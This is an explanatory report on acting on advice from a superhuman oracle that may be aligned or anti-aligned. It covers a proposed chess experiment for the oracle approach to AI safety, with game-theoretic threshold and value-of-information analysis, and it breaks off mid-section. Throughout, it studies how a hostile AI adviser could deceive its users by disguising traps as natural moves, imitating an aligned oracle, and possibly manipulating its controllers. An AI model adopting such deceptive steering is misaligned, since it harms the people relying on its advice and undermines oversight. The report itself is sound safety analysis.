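# Advice from an Oracle That May Be Aligned or Anti-Aligned

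## Advice from an oracle that may want the advisee to fail

Economics, game theory and AI safety research all study how to act on advice from someone who knows far more than the listener and may not wish the listener well. In the most extreme version, the adviser wants the listener to do either as well as possible or as badly as possible, and the listener knows the probability of each but not which is true.

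*Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) describes a chess version of this problem. A player about to face an opponent is randomly given one of two machine oracles, both much stronger at chess than either human. One always wants the player to win, while the other always wants the player to lose and makes suggestions plausible enough to follow. The player knows the odds of getting each oracle but never learns which one they have. The case is hard because the hostile oracle is likely enough that ignoring every suggestion is better than following every one. The player might do better still by following only some of them.

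An *oracle* is an adviser that knows much more than the *advisee* and can only send messages. The advisee hears the message, decides, and bears the result. An *aligned* oracle wants the advisee to do as well as possible, and an *anti-aligned* one wants it to do as badly as possible. A *misaligned* oracle is any oracle whose goals differ from the advisee's, including an anti-aligned one. The probability that the advisee assigns to the oracle being aligned, before hearing any advice, is *p*.

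Researchers became interested in message-only oracles because they worried about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with human or superhuman ability across the full range of skills. Programmers usually write code first and find the errors afterwards, which could end in disaster if an AGI took control before anyone had corrected its goals. Several researchers, including Yampolskiy and Armstrong, had therefore studied a stopgap in which the machine may only answer questions, such as how to cure cancer, over a narrow, controlled channel until its makers have verified its goals. Any harm then has to pass through a person who decides whether to believe the answer. Miller and colleagues call the approach only moderately promising and expect it to work for a short time at best. They were drawn to chess because machines already play it at a superhuman level.

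### The proposed experiment

The design borrows from AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, given only the rules. The advisee, the aligned oracle, the anti-aligned oracle and the opponent would all be machine players, trained together or in parallel. Before each move, the oracle that the advisee has drawn sends a message, which might suggest one move or several, or give reasons for its suggestions. The oracles play better than the advisee because they have more computing power. Over millions of games, the advisee would learn how far to trust the advice, and the oracles would learn how to earn or exploit that trust.

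Much of the proposal concerns how to measure the value of the advice accurately. The opponent should train separately so that it never adapts to the existence of oracles, on the grounds that people would probably first ask an AGI about the natural world, not for help against a rival who knew about it. The experimenters should also match the advisee and the opponent without any oracle present, adjusting computing power until the two are equal. The value of the advice is then the advisee's score with the oracle minus half the points. To test whether the advisee is listening at all, the experimenters could make it commit to a move before the message arrives, then let it choose only between that move and the oracle's suggestions.

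The main result would be a threshold, the value of p below which the trained advisee ignores the oracle. Miller and colleagues say that a threshold of 40% would be worse news than one of 20%. To see why, suppose, for illustration, that the players are evenly matched without the oracle, that always obeying an aligned oracle wins 95% of games, and that always obeying an anti-aligned one wins 5%. Blind obedience then helps only if p is above 50%. An advisee that stops listening at 40% has therefore gained little from its ability to judge individual suggestions, whereas one that still benefits at 25% can use advice from an oracle that is hostile three times out of four. For AGI, the higher threshold would mean that developers had to be much surer of a machine's goals before its answers were useful.

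Nearly lost positions could make the threshold look better than it is. An advisee in such a position will follow anybody's advice because it expects to lose anyway, so its choice isn't evidence of skill in handling suspect advice. "Advice from an Oracle That May Be Aligned or Anti-Aligned" proposes either tracking the advisee's own estimate of its winning chances alongside each change of move, or switching to a form of go in which the advisee maximises its final score, so that its result can nearly always get worse.

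The paper also contains some informed guesses about how the oracles would behave. An anti-aligned oracle cannot recommend obvious blunders, because the first one would end its influence. It has to steer towards positions where a natural-looking move loses several moves later, which requires knowing what looks natural to this particular advisee as well as knowing chess. If the opponent misses the refutation, the advisee may notice the trap while the game can still be saved. If the oracle gives too many strong moves to build confidence, the advisee may reach a position that it can win without help. The aligned oracle may have to pass over the best move for a good one that also looks good, because perfect endgame play can look absurd to people. The anti-aligned oracle can also copy anything the aligned oracle says.

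One acknowledged limit is that chess oracles would give no practice against an AGI that could manipulate its controllers into acting against their own interests. Another is that developers who had outwitted a chess oracle might wrongly conclude that they could handle such an AGI.

Nobody appears to have built the two oracles. Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2021) published a shorter version under the same title, but it is still only a proposal. They add that if players cannot make reasonable use of such oracles, the oracle approach to AGI is less likely to be useful. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a survey of chess research on humans, engines and language models, lists reliance on advice among the questions that researchers have studied in human players but developed much less for artificial ones.

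Some related work partly matches this setting. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024) describes strong chess engines that shared a game with much weaker ones modelled on human play. One variant aimed only to help its weak partner, and another only to trick the weak player on the other side. Against the strong engine Leela, the tricking variant scored 62.5% and the helping variant 57.0%. The authors suspect that tricking is easier because it requires looking fewer moves ahead, with no partner in between. This is mildly discouraging for an advisee, but these engines made moves rather than giving advice, and no player had to guess whose side they were on. Outside chess, the agents in *Peer Learning* (2023) recommended actions to one another in simulated control tasks, and learned to ignore untrustworthy peers even when following the bad advice did no short-term harm. Each agent had several advisers,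 but they were fellow learners and lacked an oracle's large advantage in knowledge. People have also played chess with human advisers, some of whom lied.

### Other kinds of bad adviser

An anti-aligned oracle differs from an incompetent one in which errors it makes. *Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025) models both kinds of adviser. Its boundedly rational expert picks the best action with probability 1 − ε and spreads the small remaining probability ε over the other actions. Its adversarial expert shows the learner an optimal outcome with some probability, and otherwise an outcome that steers the learner's beliefs in the wrong direction. An advisee who double-checks each suggestion will catch an incompetent adviser's mistakes at its usual rate, but will catch far fewer of an anti-aligned oracle's, because the oracle chooses mistakes that are hard to spot. In the most similar chess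 experiment, reported in *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026), a deliberate saboteur did much more damage to a team of language-model agents than a weak but honest player did.

A biased adviser has its own goal, and any loss to the advisee is a side effect. The investment adviser in *The Point of No Return* (2026), a study of deception by language models, works on commission. It sees expected returns, volatility and commissions, while the investor sees only public product descriptions and the recommendation. If the best product also pays the best commission, this adviser gives excellent advice. Miller and colleagues suggest a chess counterpart, an oracle whose only goal is to get the opponent's queen captured at some point in the game. Many of its recommended moves might be worth playing even though it is misaligned.

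An adviser that always lies is the least dangerous of these advisers, provided the advisee knows that it always lies. If a prize is behind one of two doors and the liar always names the empty one, the advisee can open the other door and win every time. With ten doors, the advisee can still rule out the one the liar names. An anti-aligned oracle, however, tells the truth whenever the truth will do more harm than a lie would, so the advisee cannot benefit by doing the opposite of what it advises.

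### Updating on a suggestion

Bayes' rule gives the exact amount by which a suggestion should change the advisee's opinion of the oracle. Write *a* for the probability that an aligned oracle would have sent this kind of message and *b* for the probability that an anti-aligned one would have. The new probability of alignment, the *posterior*, is

p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·b).

Suppose the oracle has a 30% chance of being aligned, and that an aligned oracle's suggestions look sound to the advisee 90% of the time and an anti-aligned oracle's 60% of the time. A suggestion that looks sound raises the probability of alignment to about 39%, and one that looks unsound lowers it to about 10%. If the anti-aligned oracle learns to make its suggestions look sound 90% of the time too, the advice no longer changes the probability.

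To decide what to do, the advisee needs both the posterior and its *baseline*, the result it can expect if it ignores the oracle. Against an equal opponent, the baseline is half the points. With the earlier illustrative figures, blindly obeying the oracle at p = 30% wins 0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 5%, or 32% of games, well below the baseline. If the advisee expected to win only one game in ten from its position, 32% would be an improvement, provided that following the oracle's advice could still achieve it.

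The oracle's messages are *cheap talk* because the oracle gives up nothing by sending them, and they bind nobody and need not be true. Either kind of oracle can say "I want you to win", for example. A costly signal requires a sacrifice from the sender. Miller and colleagues retell the perhaps apocryphal story of Scaevola, a Roman captive who held his hand in a fire to convince an enemy king that Rome had plenty of men as determined as he was. Cheap talk also differs from messages that the advisee can verify. In the standard models of verifiable messages that Sobel (2007) describes in *Cheap Talk*, the available messages depend on the facts, so an oracle can show the advisee a forced checkmate only if one exists.

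### Equilibrium, and why a known enemy is useless

How an advisee should read a message depends on how the oracle chooses it, and the oracle chooses with the advisee's reading in mind. Game theorists resolve this circularity by looking for an *equilibrium*. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, gives the usual definition, which has three conditions: the sender's message is the best it can send given how the receiver will react, the receiver's action is the best it can take given its beliefs, and those beliefs follow from Bayes' rule for every message the sender actually uses. For example, an aligned oracle that names the door with the prize and an advisee that opens the named door are in equilibrium, because neither could gain by changing its strategy alone.

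The same two parties have another equilibrium, in which the oracle names a door at random and the advisee ignores it. The oracle gains nothing by giving informative advice that will be ignored, and the advisee gains nothing by following random advice. This is called a *babbling* equilibrium, and every cheap-talk game has one, even when the players want the same outcome.

Two further terms describe what the advisee learns about the oracle. In a *pooling* equilibrium, both types behave alike. If both recommend the same sound opening move, the advisee gets a good move but no hint about which oracle it drew. In a *separating* equilibrium, the types behave differently, which reveals which one the advisee has. For example, an aligned oracle might point out a move that leaves the advisee far enough ahead to win without further help, which the anti-aligned oracle would never do, even to earn trust.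 Miller and colleagues illustrate the contrast with a game about doors and prizes. They also mention a "false separating equilibrium", in which the advisee wrongly concludes that the oracle is friendly. Strictly, this cannot be an equilibrium under the definition above, because an advisee using Bayes' rule would account for the chance that an anti-aligned oracle was imitating an aligned one. But the term fairly describes what could happen to an advisee whose training had not prepared it for the trick.

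Suppose now that the advisee is certain its oracle is anti-aligned. A prize lies behind the left or the right door with equal chance, and the oracle knows which. In equilibrium, the oracle's message cannot affect the advisee's choice, so the advisee finds the prize half the time, as it would with no oracle. To see why, suppose that hearing "left" made the advisee more likely to open the left door than hearing "right" did. The oracle would then say "left" exactly when the prize was on the right. An advisee that understood this would open the right door on hearing "left", which contradicts the assumption. The same argument rules out the case where hearing "left" makes the advisee less likely to open the left door.

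The result holds for every *zero-sum* game, one in which each side's gain is the other's loss. The advisee can always get at least its baseline by ignoring the oracle. The oracle can always prevent it from getting more by sending noise, because no response to noise beats the best uninformed choice. The equilibrium payoff must therefore equal the baseline. Wolitzky likewise states that every equilibrium of such a game gives the same payoff as babbling. The oracle's messages may still carry a little information, but not enough to change the decision. For example, an advisee that puts 80% probability on the left door will still open it after a message that moves the probability to 75% or 85%.

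The result is narrower than "never listen to an enemy". Wolitzky notes that it does not extend to parties who rank the outcomes in opposite order but whose strengths of preference are not exactly opposite. Sobel lists some common interest among the conditions for meaningful cheap talk, but says only that this "naively" rules out communication with enemies.

When the sender's and receiver's interests only partly agree, the sender's advice can be partly informative. In an example of Wolitzky's, the right amount for the receiver is 0, ¼, ½ or ¾, and the sender always wants 3/16 more than that. The receiver can't trust exact reports, because when the right amount is 0, an honest report would leave the sender 3/16 below what it wants, while claiming ¼ would leave it only 1/16 above. The receiver can still trust a coarser report of "low" or "high" if ¼ is common enough compared with 0, and ¾ compared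 with ½. So a biased adviser may be worth listening to on the broad question but not on the details.

The chess player's position differs from all of these because the player does not know which kind of oracle is speaking. Once p is above zero, the step in the proof where the oracle sends noise no longer works. An anti-aligned oracle can make its own messages worthless, but this does not remove the value of the messages an aligned oracle would have sent in its place. To hold the advisee to its baseline, the anti-aligned oracle has to imitate the aligned one closely enough that following the advice no longer helps.

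## When to follow a suggestion that cannot be checked

Suppose that the advisee hears one suggestion, has no way of judging it, and must either follow it or ignore it. If it ignores the suggestion, it gets its baseline. If it follows, it does better than the baseline by an amount *G* when the oracle is aligned, and worse by an amount *L* when the oracle is anti-aligned. On average, following therefore changes the advisee's result by

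p·G − (1 − p)·L.

The advisee should follow when this is positive, which means when

p > L / (G + L).

How likely the oracle must be to be aligned before an advisee should follow it depends only on the ratio of G to L. For example, an advisee that stands to gain three times as much as it could lose should follow any oracle that is more than 25% likely to be aligned.

### One oracle, three chess positions

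The threshold can vary enormously within a single game of chess. The table below uses invented winning chances and leaves out draws.

| Position | Ignoring the oracle | Following an aligned oracle | Following an anti-aligned oracle | G | L | Threshold for p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly hopeless | 2% | 60% | 0% | 58 | 2 | about 3% |
| Even | 50% | 95% | 5% | 45 | 45 | 50% |
| Winning | 90% | 99% | 5% | 9 | 85 | about 90% |

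An oracle with a 30% chance of being aligned is well worth following in the hopeless position, where it raises the advisee's chances of winning from 2% to 18%. Following it is a mistake in the even position, which reuses the earlier figures, and in the winning position, where it would lower the advisee's chances from 90% to about 33%. Even an oracle with an 80% chance of being aligned isn't worth following in the winning position, because the advisee would then win only about 80% of games.

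These figures assume that the advisee follows the oracle for the rest of the game. The threshold for a single move may be much higher, because one good move usually helps less than one blunder hurts. If the best move in an even position raises the advisee's chances from 50% to 55%, and a well-disguised blunder cuts them to 5%, the threshold is 45/50, or 90%. An oracle that is 60% likely to be aligned would then be worth following for the whole game but not for one move, because the benefit of good advice adds up over many moves, while a single blunder can do nearly all the harm a hostile oracle can do.

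Doctors face a similar choice when they have to decide whether to treat a patient and no further tests are available. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) describes Pauker and Kassirer's classic rule, which is that a doctor should treat when the probability of disease is above 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. This is the rule above with B in place of G and H in place of L.

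*Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives two examples that resemble the hopeless and winning positions. Doctors may treat malaria, which can kill quickly, even when the patient probably has something else, but they want to be nearly certain before they give chemotherapy to a patient with a suspicious lung lesion. Djulbegovic and colleagues also allow for patients who mind the harms of treatment more than the harms of disease. An advisee that minds a loss twice as much as an equal gain should likewise double L, which raises its threshold in the even position from 50% to 67%.

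### An anti-aligned oracle that responds

An anti-aligned oracle can adapt its advice to the advisee's policy, so L may depend on p. By contrast, the harm a medical treatment does is not affected by how reluctant doctors are to prescribe it.

Miller and colleagues describe a game in which this is easy to work out. A prize is behind one of N doors, the oracle knows which, and the advisee may open one door. The advisee should follow the oracle's advice whenever p is above 1/N. With ten doors, even an oracle with an 85% chance of being anti-aligned is worth following, because its advice raises the chance of winning from 10% to at least 15%. The threshold rule gives the same answer. A blind guess wins with probability 1/N, so G is 1 − 1/N. If the anti-aligned oracle always names a wrong door, L is 1/N. G and L add up to 1, so the threshold is 1/N.

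The paper does not work out how the anti-aligned oracle should respond to this rule, so the equilibrium below is original to this report. In it, the aligned oracle always names the right door.

When p is above 1/N, the anti-aligned oracle always names a wrong door at random. The prize is then behind the named door with probability p and behind each other door with a probability below 1/N, so the advisee opens the named door. Neither oracle could do better by changing its advice.

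When p is below 1/N, it would be a mistake for the anti-aligned oracle to name a wrong door every time. Suppose that there are four doors and p is 0.1. The prize would be behind the named door 10% of the time and behind each of the others 30% of the time. The advisee could avoid the named door and win 30% of the time, which is better than the 25% it gets by guessing. To prevent this, the anti-aligned oracle names the right door with probability

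(1/N − p) / (1 − p).

In the example, this is 1/6. The prize is then behind the named door with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/6 = 0.25, the same as for each of the other doors. The advice is worthless, so the advisee may as well open a door at random. The anti-aligned oracle has no reason to change its behaviour, because a random choice wins a quarter of the time whatever the oracle says.

The anti-aligned oracle has cut L from 0.25 to about 0.083 by occasionally telling the truth. With the new L, the threshold is exactly 0.1, which is the advisee's p, so following the advice neither helps nor hurts. The medical rule does not allow for such a change in L, because it assumes that benefits and harms do not depend on the probability of disease.

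The advisee's best equilibrium therefore gives it a win probability of max(p, 1/N). Babbling is also an equilibrium when p is above 1/N, but under babbling the advisee wins only 1/N of the time.

Longer or more elaborate messages wouldn't raise the maximum. The advisee could protect itself by sometimes opening a door regardless of the message, but it would then also ignore an aligned oracle. If it does this with probability r, its chance of winning is at most r/N + (1 − r)·p. This is a weighted average of 1/N and p, so it can't exceed the larger of the two. The result depends on the game having only one round. In the two-round version that Miller and colleagues also describe, an oracle may have a reason to earn trust.

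### Why doing the opposite fails

Doing the opposite of what the oracle suggests works if the oracle is a known liar, or if it is only probably hostile, provided that a hostile oracle lies out of habit. With two doors and p = 0.1, the prize is behind the named door only 10% of the time, so an advisee that opens the other door wins 90% of the time.

But suppose the anti-aligned oracle knows the advisee will do the opposite of what it says. It will then name the door with the prize. An aligned oracle that keeps giving honest advice will name the same door, so the advisee will miss the prize every time. If the aligned oracle also knows about the policy, it can help by naming the other door, but the advisee will then win only when the oracle is aligned, which is 10% of the time. Tossing a coin would win half the time. Reversing the advice only swaps the meanings of "left" and "right", and both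 oracles can adjust to that.

Reversing advice doesn't work well with incompetent advisers either. *Reversed stupidity is not intelligence*, an essay on the website LessWrong, argues that bad reasoning does not reliably lead to false conclusions. An adviser that guesses among four doors is right a quarter of the time, so picking a different door doesn't improve the odds. To be wrong every time, the adviser would have to be able to identify at least one empty door.

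### What misplaced trust costs

On average, an oracle cannot hurt an advisee that knows p and responds optimally, because ignoring the advice is always an option. In the door game, the advisee doesn't need to predict what the anti-aligned oracle will do. As long as the aligned oracle names the right door, following the advice wins with probability p or more, and choosing blindly wins with probability 1/N, so the advisee can follow the advice when p is greater than 1/N and choose blindly otherwise.

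This guarantee holds on average over both kinds of oracle. If there are two doors and p is 0.6, an advisee that follows the advice wins 60% of the time overall, but it always loses when the oracle is anti-aligned. The guarantee also assumes that the advisee can ignore the message, which may not be true if the oracle is an AGI that can manipulate its controllers.

The advisee can do worse than its baseline if it overestimates p. Suppose that there are four doors and the true p is 0.1, but the advisee believes it is 0.5. It follows the advice and expects to win half the time. An anti-aligned oracle that knows how trusting the advisee is no longer needs to tell the truth one time in six, so it always names a wrong door. The advisee wins 10% of the time, compared with 25% if it had ignored the oracle. In general, the cost of following an oracle that the advisee should have ignored is

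(1 − p)·L − p·G,

where p is the true probability. In this example it is 0.225 − 0.075, or 0.15.

An error in the advisee's estimate of p does no harm if the estimate is still on the correct side of the threshold. With four doors, an advisee that believes p is 0.5 when it is really 0.3 still makes the right choice. Underestimating p can make the advisee miss a large gain. If the true p is 0.5 and the advisee thinks it is 0.1, it ignores the oracle and wins 25% of the time instead of 50%, though it is no worse off than it would be without an oracle. Overestimating p can make it worse off by as much as L, which is 2 percentage points in the hopeless chess position and 85 in the winning one.

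*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports that people generally do not discount advice from biased advisers as much as they should, even when the advisers disclose their conflicts of interest. Those advisers were biased but were not trying to make anyone fail, so the finding may not apply exactly to an oracle that may be anti-aligned. An advisee that can't estimate p at all needs a different rule, one that protects it in the worst case.

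### What it is worth to know the oracle's type

Suppose that the advisee could find out for certain which oracle it has before deciding. It would follow an aligned oracle and ignore an anti-aligned one, and gain p·G on average. Without this knowledge, it gains p·G − (1 − p)·L if it follows the advice and nothing if it doesn't. The value of knowing the type is the difference between what it gets with the knowledge and the best it can do without, which works out as

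min(p·G, (1 − p)·L).

If p is below the threshold, the advisee would have ignored the oracle, so knowing whether the oracle is aligned lets it benefit from good advice it would have missed, which is worth p·G. If p is above the threshold, the advisee would have followed the oracle, so the knowledge saves it from bad advice, which is worth (1 − p)·L. The knowledge is therefore worth the smaller of the two amounts. As p rises, p·G rises and (1 − p)·L falls, so the knowledge is worth most where they are equal, which is at the threshold.

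Knowing the oracle's type is most valuable at the threshold, where it is worth 22.5 percentage points in the even chess position, about 8 in the winning position, and about 2 in the hopeless one, where the advisee has so little to lose that the type hardly matters. The value drops quickly away from the threshold. In the even position with p at 90%, it is only 4.5 points, because the advisee would have followed the advice anyway and would usually have been right.

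The formula is an original derivation, but it is a special case of the expected value of perfect information. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* defines this as the expected benefit of deciding with perfect information minus the expected benefit of deciding with current information. No new information can be worth more than this, so it also limits how much testing the oracle is worth to an advisee. *The Value of Information and Intensity of Preference* shows that the peak also occurs outside the oracle case. Under quite general conditions, information is worth most to someone who is indifferent between the options, and less as their preference for one grows.

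The formula assumes that the advisee ignores an oracle it knows to be anti-aligned, but an advisee that learned the type secretly could do better. Suppose there are two doors and p is 0.9, so an anti-aligned oracle always names the wrong door. An advisee that has secretly identified such an oracle can open the other door and win every time. If the oracle knew it had been identified, the advisee would have to guess, and its win rate over both kinds of oracle would be 95%. In chess, secretly knowing the type would usually help much less, because ruling out one bad move still leaves many others to choose from.

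When the conflict of interest is milder, learning about the adviser's motives can do harm. *When mandatory disclosure hurts* (Li and Madarász, 2008) compares experts who must disclose their bias with experts who need not, and finds that in many cases both the expert and the decision maker do better without disclosure. One reason is that a more biased expert can communicate more precisely when its bias is hidden.

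*Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026) models how news about a conflict between an adviser and a decision maker can make advice worse. The right answer lies somewhere between 0 and 1, and the value of advice depends on the expected conflict, roughly how far the adviser would like to push the answer. As the conflict grows, the adviser can convey fewer distinct messages, until the advice carries no information and further conflict makes no difference. In the range where two messages are possible, the decision maker's mean squared error is 1/48 plus the square of the expected conflict. If the expected conflict is 0.15, the error is about 0.043. If a public report then reveals that the conflict is either 0.10 or 0.20, with equal probability, the average error rises to about 0.046, because learning that the conflict is 0.20 raises the error more than learning that it is 0.10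 lowers it.

In the door game, by contrast, learning more about p helps the advisee. With four doors and p at 0.25, the advisee wins 25% of the time. Suppose it then learns whether p is 0.05 or 0.45, which are equally likely. It can ignore the oracle when p is 0.05 and still win 25% of the time, and it wins 45% of the time by following the oracle when p is 0.45, for an average of 35%.

### Delegating to an agent with uncertain values

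Following a suggestion that one can't check is much like letting the oracle make the decision. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) ask when a person (the *principal*) should delegate decisions to an AI agent. The principal may be uncertain about the agent's values, accuracy, and *reach* (the options and problems it has access to). The threshold rule covers the simplest case, in which the agent's values are either the same as the principal's or the exact opposite.

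They first consider *universal delegation*, where the principal would be willing to hand any decision to the agent. If the agent shares the principal's values, this requires a condition called total trust, which Dorst and colleagues introduced in 2021. Total trust means that, for every quantity and every value of t, if the principal learns that the agent expects the quantity to be at least t, the principal also expects it to be at least t.

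If the agent's values may differ from the principal's, the requirement is even stricter. The agent must prefer one action to another whenever the principal would after learning exactly what the agent believes and wants. An oracle with any chance of being anti-aligned fails this test, because under the threshold rule, even if the oracle is 99% likely to be aligned, the advisee should refuse its advice on any decision where L is more than 99 times G, such as one that risks a fortune to save a small fee.

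Delegating a particular kind of decision is much easier to justify. In one of the paper's examples, the principal thinks there is a 50% chance of rain and is about to be offered a bet on it at an unknown price. The agent shares the principal's values but is badly underconfident. When it puts the chance of rain at 60%, rain is certain, and when it puts the chance at 40%, there will be no rain. The agent will turn down some bets that the principal, knowing how underconfident the agent is, would take. The principal should still delegate, because the agent's choices are never worse than the principal's would be and are sometimes better.

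Herrmann and colleagues also show how misalignment can cancel out an advantage in knowledge. Alice may open a box that is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8. She always opens it and earns 2 on average. Bob can look in another box and rule out one of the three values, but he is equally likely to overvalue every payoff by 4 or undervalue every payoff by 3. Based on the paper's table of all twelve cases, letting Bob decide would earn Alice about 1.92, so she should decide for herself. With the same information and no distortion, Bob would earn her about 2.33. The paper's own score understates how well Bob does because it leaves out two of his gains, but it also implies that Alice should decide.

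The paper compares agents that face different problems by scoring each one on the expected size of its mistakes minus the expected size of its gains, so a lower score is better. In another example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values, but Alice can choose from three boxes and Bob has two more that always pay. Alice scores −0.11 and Bob scores −1.57, so she should delegate to him, and she would still benefit if he charged a fee smaller than the difference between their scores.

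An agent with enough reach can be worth using even if it wants the principal to do as badly as possible. Suppose that Alice's best option is worth 3 to her and that Bob must choose among options worth between 5 and 10 to her. If he is hostile, he will pick the one worth 5, and Alice will still gain 2. L is therefore negative, and she should delegate whatever the value of p.

An oracle that can only send messages is less likely to be useful in this way. It can't take any action that the advisee couldn't take alone, although it can suggest one that the advisee had never considered. If the advisee can't check the suggestion, it can't tell whether the new option is better than its old ones or much worse, so it needs an independent reason to think that the worst outcome is acceptable. In the nearly hopeless chess position, the advisee has such a reason, because even the worst advice can lower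 its chances by only 2 percentage points.

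## What a suggestion reveals about the oracle's intentions

Most advisees can partly judge the advice they get. A chess player, for example, can see whether a suggested move immediately loses a piece or fits a sensible plan. But when the oracle may be anti-aligned, following only the suggestions that look good can be worse than ignoring the oracle altogether.

Suppose that p is 0.5. An aligned oracle suggests the best move, which looks good to the advisee 60% of the time, because strong moves are sometimes hard to understand. An anti-aligned oracle suggests a trap, which looks good 90% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a good-looking suggestion lowers the probability that the oracle is aligned to

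0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.4,

and an odd-looking one raises it to

0.5 × 0.4 / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.8.

If following the best move adds 10 percentage points to the advisee's chance of winning and following a trap subtracts 10, the advisee loses 1.5 points on average by following only good-looking suggestions and gains 1.5 by following only odd-looking ones.

Traps can look better than the best move because the anti-aligned oracle has more moves to choose from. A position usually has one or a few best moves but many bad ones. Suppose there are 22 bad moves, each with an independent 10% chance of looking good to the advisee. A bad move picked at random would fool the advisee only 10% of the time, but an oracle that can search all 22 has about a 90% chance (1 − 0.9²²) of finding at least one that looks good.

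A stronger player can learn more from whether a suggestion looks good. If each bad move had only a 2% chance of looking good, an anti-aligned oracle would find a bad move that looks good 36% of the time, and a good-looking suggestion would raise the posterior probability that the oracle is aligned to about 0.63. But the advisee has to be very accurate before a good-looking suggestion should increase its trust. Even an advisee that correctly rejects 95% of bad moves should become more suspicious when a suggestion looks good.

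The advisee can't gain for long by following odd-looking moves instead. Once the anti-aligned oracle notices, it can easily find bad moves that look odd and suggest those. If it does this 40% of the time, its suggestions look odd as often as the aligned oracle's, and the posterior stays at 0.5 whatever the advisee sees. If it did this more often, good-looking suggestions would become evidence of alignment, and the advisee would go back to following them. So if the aligned oracle doesn't change its behaviour, and both kinds of bad move do equal harm, the advisee ends up learning nothing about the oracle's intentions from how a suggestion looks.

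### What the aligned oracle can do

Suppose that whenever its best move looks odd, the aligned oracle suggests a good-looking move that adds 7 points instead of the 10 its best move would add. If the advisee follows every good-looking suggestion, the aligned oracle adds 8.8 points on average. It would add only 6 if it always suggested its best move and the advisee ignored the odd-looking ones.

Comprehensible advice is a weak signal of alignment. If all of the aligned oracle's suggestions look good and 90% of the anti-aligned oracle's do, a good-looking suggestion raises the probability that the oracle is aligned only from 0.5 to 0.53. The player may not believe an aligned oracle that insists on its best move. This happened to an honest adviser in Deception Chess, a set of games in which some of the human advisers lied.

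A player may also understand a move without being able to play on from it. People who copy an engine's moves often can't follow them up, and this problem motivated *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*. In one of its formats, a coin toss before each move decided whether a strong engine or its weak partner would play. The most successful new engine used models of the other players to look two moves ahead, counting each side's move separately. It gave away more of its winning chances per move than the standard engine Leela on the other team (1.37 percentage points against 1.16), but its weak partner gave away less than Leela's partner (3.37 against 4.21). The new engine's team scored 66.5% against Leela's team, even though the engine scored only 14% against Leela in ordinary chess. Some of this advantage came from setting traps for Leela's partner, so the team's score doesn't purely measure how much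 the engine helped its own partner.

Advice can take the advisee's limits into account in the same way. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) tested chess recommendations chosen according to how the person would probably play afterwards. When the system could intervene only a limited number of times, these recommendations worked better than the objectively best moves, especially for weak and average players. This held in simulations and in a study with people, but the study assumed that people followed every recommendation exactly. The paper therefore shows that an aligned oracle can choose more useful advice, but not that a suspicious advisee would accept it.

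Advice may help even when the advisee doesn't follow it. In *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy*, Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) had CICERO, an AI system that plays the negotiation game Diplomacy at a superhuman level, advise players in a dozen games. Novices who received advice could compete with experienced players, and just reading the advice could be an advantage. An oracle's suggestion could presumably also prompt an advisee to look at something it had missed, although a hostile oracle could choose where to direct the advisee's attention.

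### What the anti-aligned oracle has to know

An anti-aligned oracle can be skilled at chess without knowing which bad moves its advisee will accept. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) tested whether the engine Stockfish would play like a weaker human if it searched fewer moves ahead, and found that it did not. Stockfish matched human moves most often when it searched to depth 15, but it matched them more often at depth 1 than at depth 5. None of these versions resembled players of a particular strength.

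Models trained on human games do much better. On one test set of online blitz games, Maia-2 predicted the human's move 52.0% of the time. Allie, described in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024), reached 55.9%, and Maia-3, described in *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), reached 57.1%. Mistakes are harder to predict than good moves. *Maia-2* (2024) suggests this is because players try to avoid them, so the mistakes they do make are more random.

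However, an anti-aligned oracle only has to find a bad move that the advisee will accept. It doesn't have to predict the exact move the advisee would play alone. *Otter* (Kumar S, 2026) describes a model that ranked the human's actual move among its five most likely 91% of the time. An oracle could use a list of five like this as a rough guide to which moves look natural, and suggest the worst one.

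The right trap depends on the advisee's skill. *Playing Dumb* (2026) collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 predicts that a weak player will blunder and a stronger player will find the best move. A blunder here is a move that lowers the player's winning chances by more than 10 percentage points compared with the best move. In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, engines designed around a weak player did not always work well with a stronger one. The researchers suspect that these engines made inferior moves to set traps, and that the stronger player didn't fall for them.

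How often people blunder also depends on how much time they have left. Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, gave a model of human play access to each player's remaining time. In positions where players had less than 5% of their starting time, humans blundered 11.6% of the time and the model 11.4%. A version without access to the clock blundered 9.5% of the time. A model that matches the overall rate may not predict individual blunders, but it would help an anti-aligned oracle decide when to give bad advice.

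An anti-aligned oracle might not have to suggest an objectively bad move. Miller and colleagues point out that some drawn positions are easy for a person to hold while others require a series of difficult moves. An oracle could lead the advisee into the difficult kind, and an advisee who checked each move with an engine would see nothing wrong. *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal* (Park, 2026), which has not been peer reviewed, found 1,661 common opening positions that Stockfish rates as almost exactly equal. Human results still favoured one side in many of them, and the pattern reappeared in games between a separate set of accounts. But the typical advantage was only about 2 percentage points and could partly reflect which players choose those openings. This kind of steering may therefore do little harm in the opening, unless the oracle can find positions that are much more lopsided than usual.

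The evidence suggests that an oracle could model human error well enough to set traps, at least against unsuspecting players. But none of these studies measured how often people accept a bad move that someone else suggests. The models also learned from players who had no reason to suspect an adviser, and a suspicious player may spend longer checking the moves that normally seem natural.

### How much the advisee can check

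Miller and colleagues use a simpler task than chess to show how the value of advice depends on checking it. The advisee chooses the inputs to a mathematical function and receives the output as its payoff. An oracle that knows more about the function suggests inputs.

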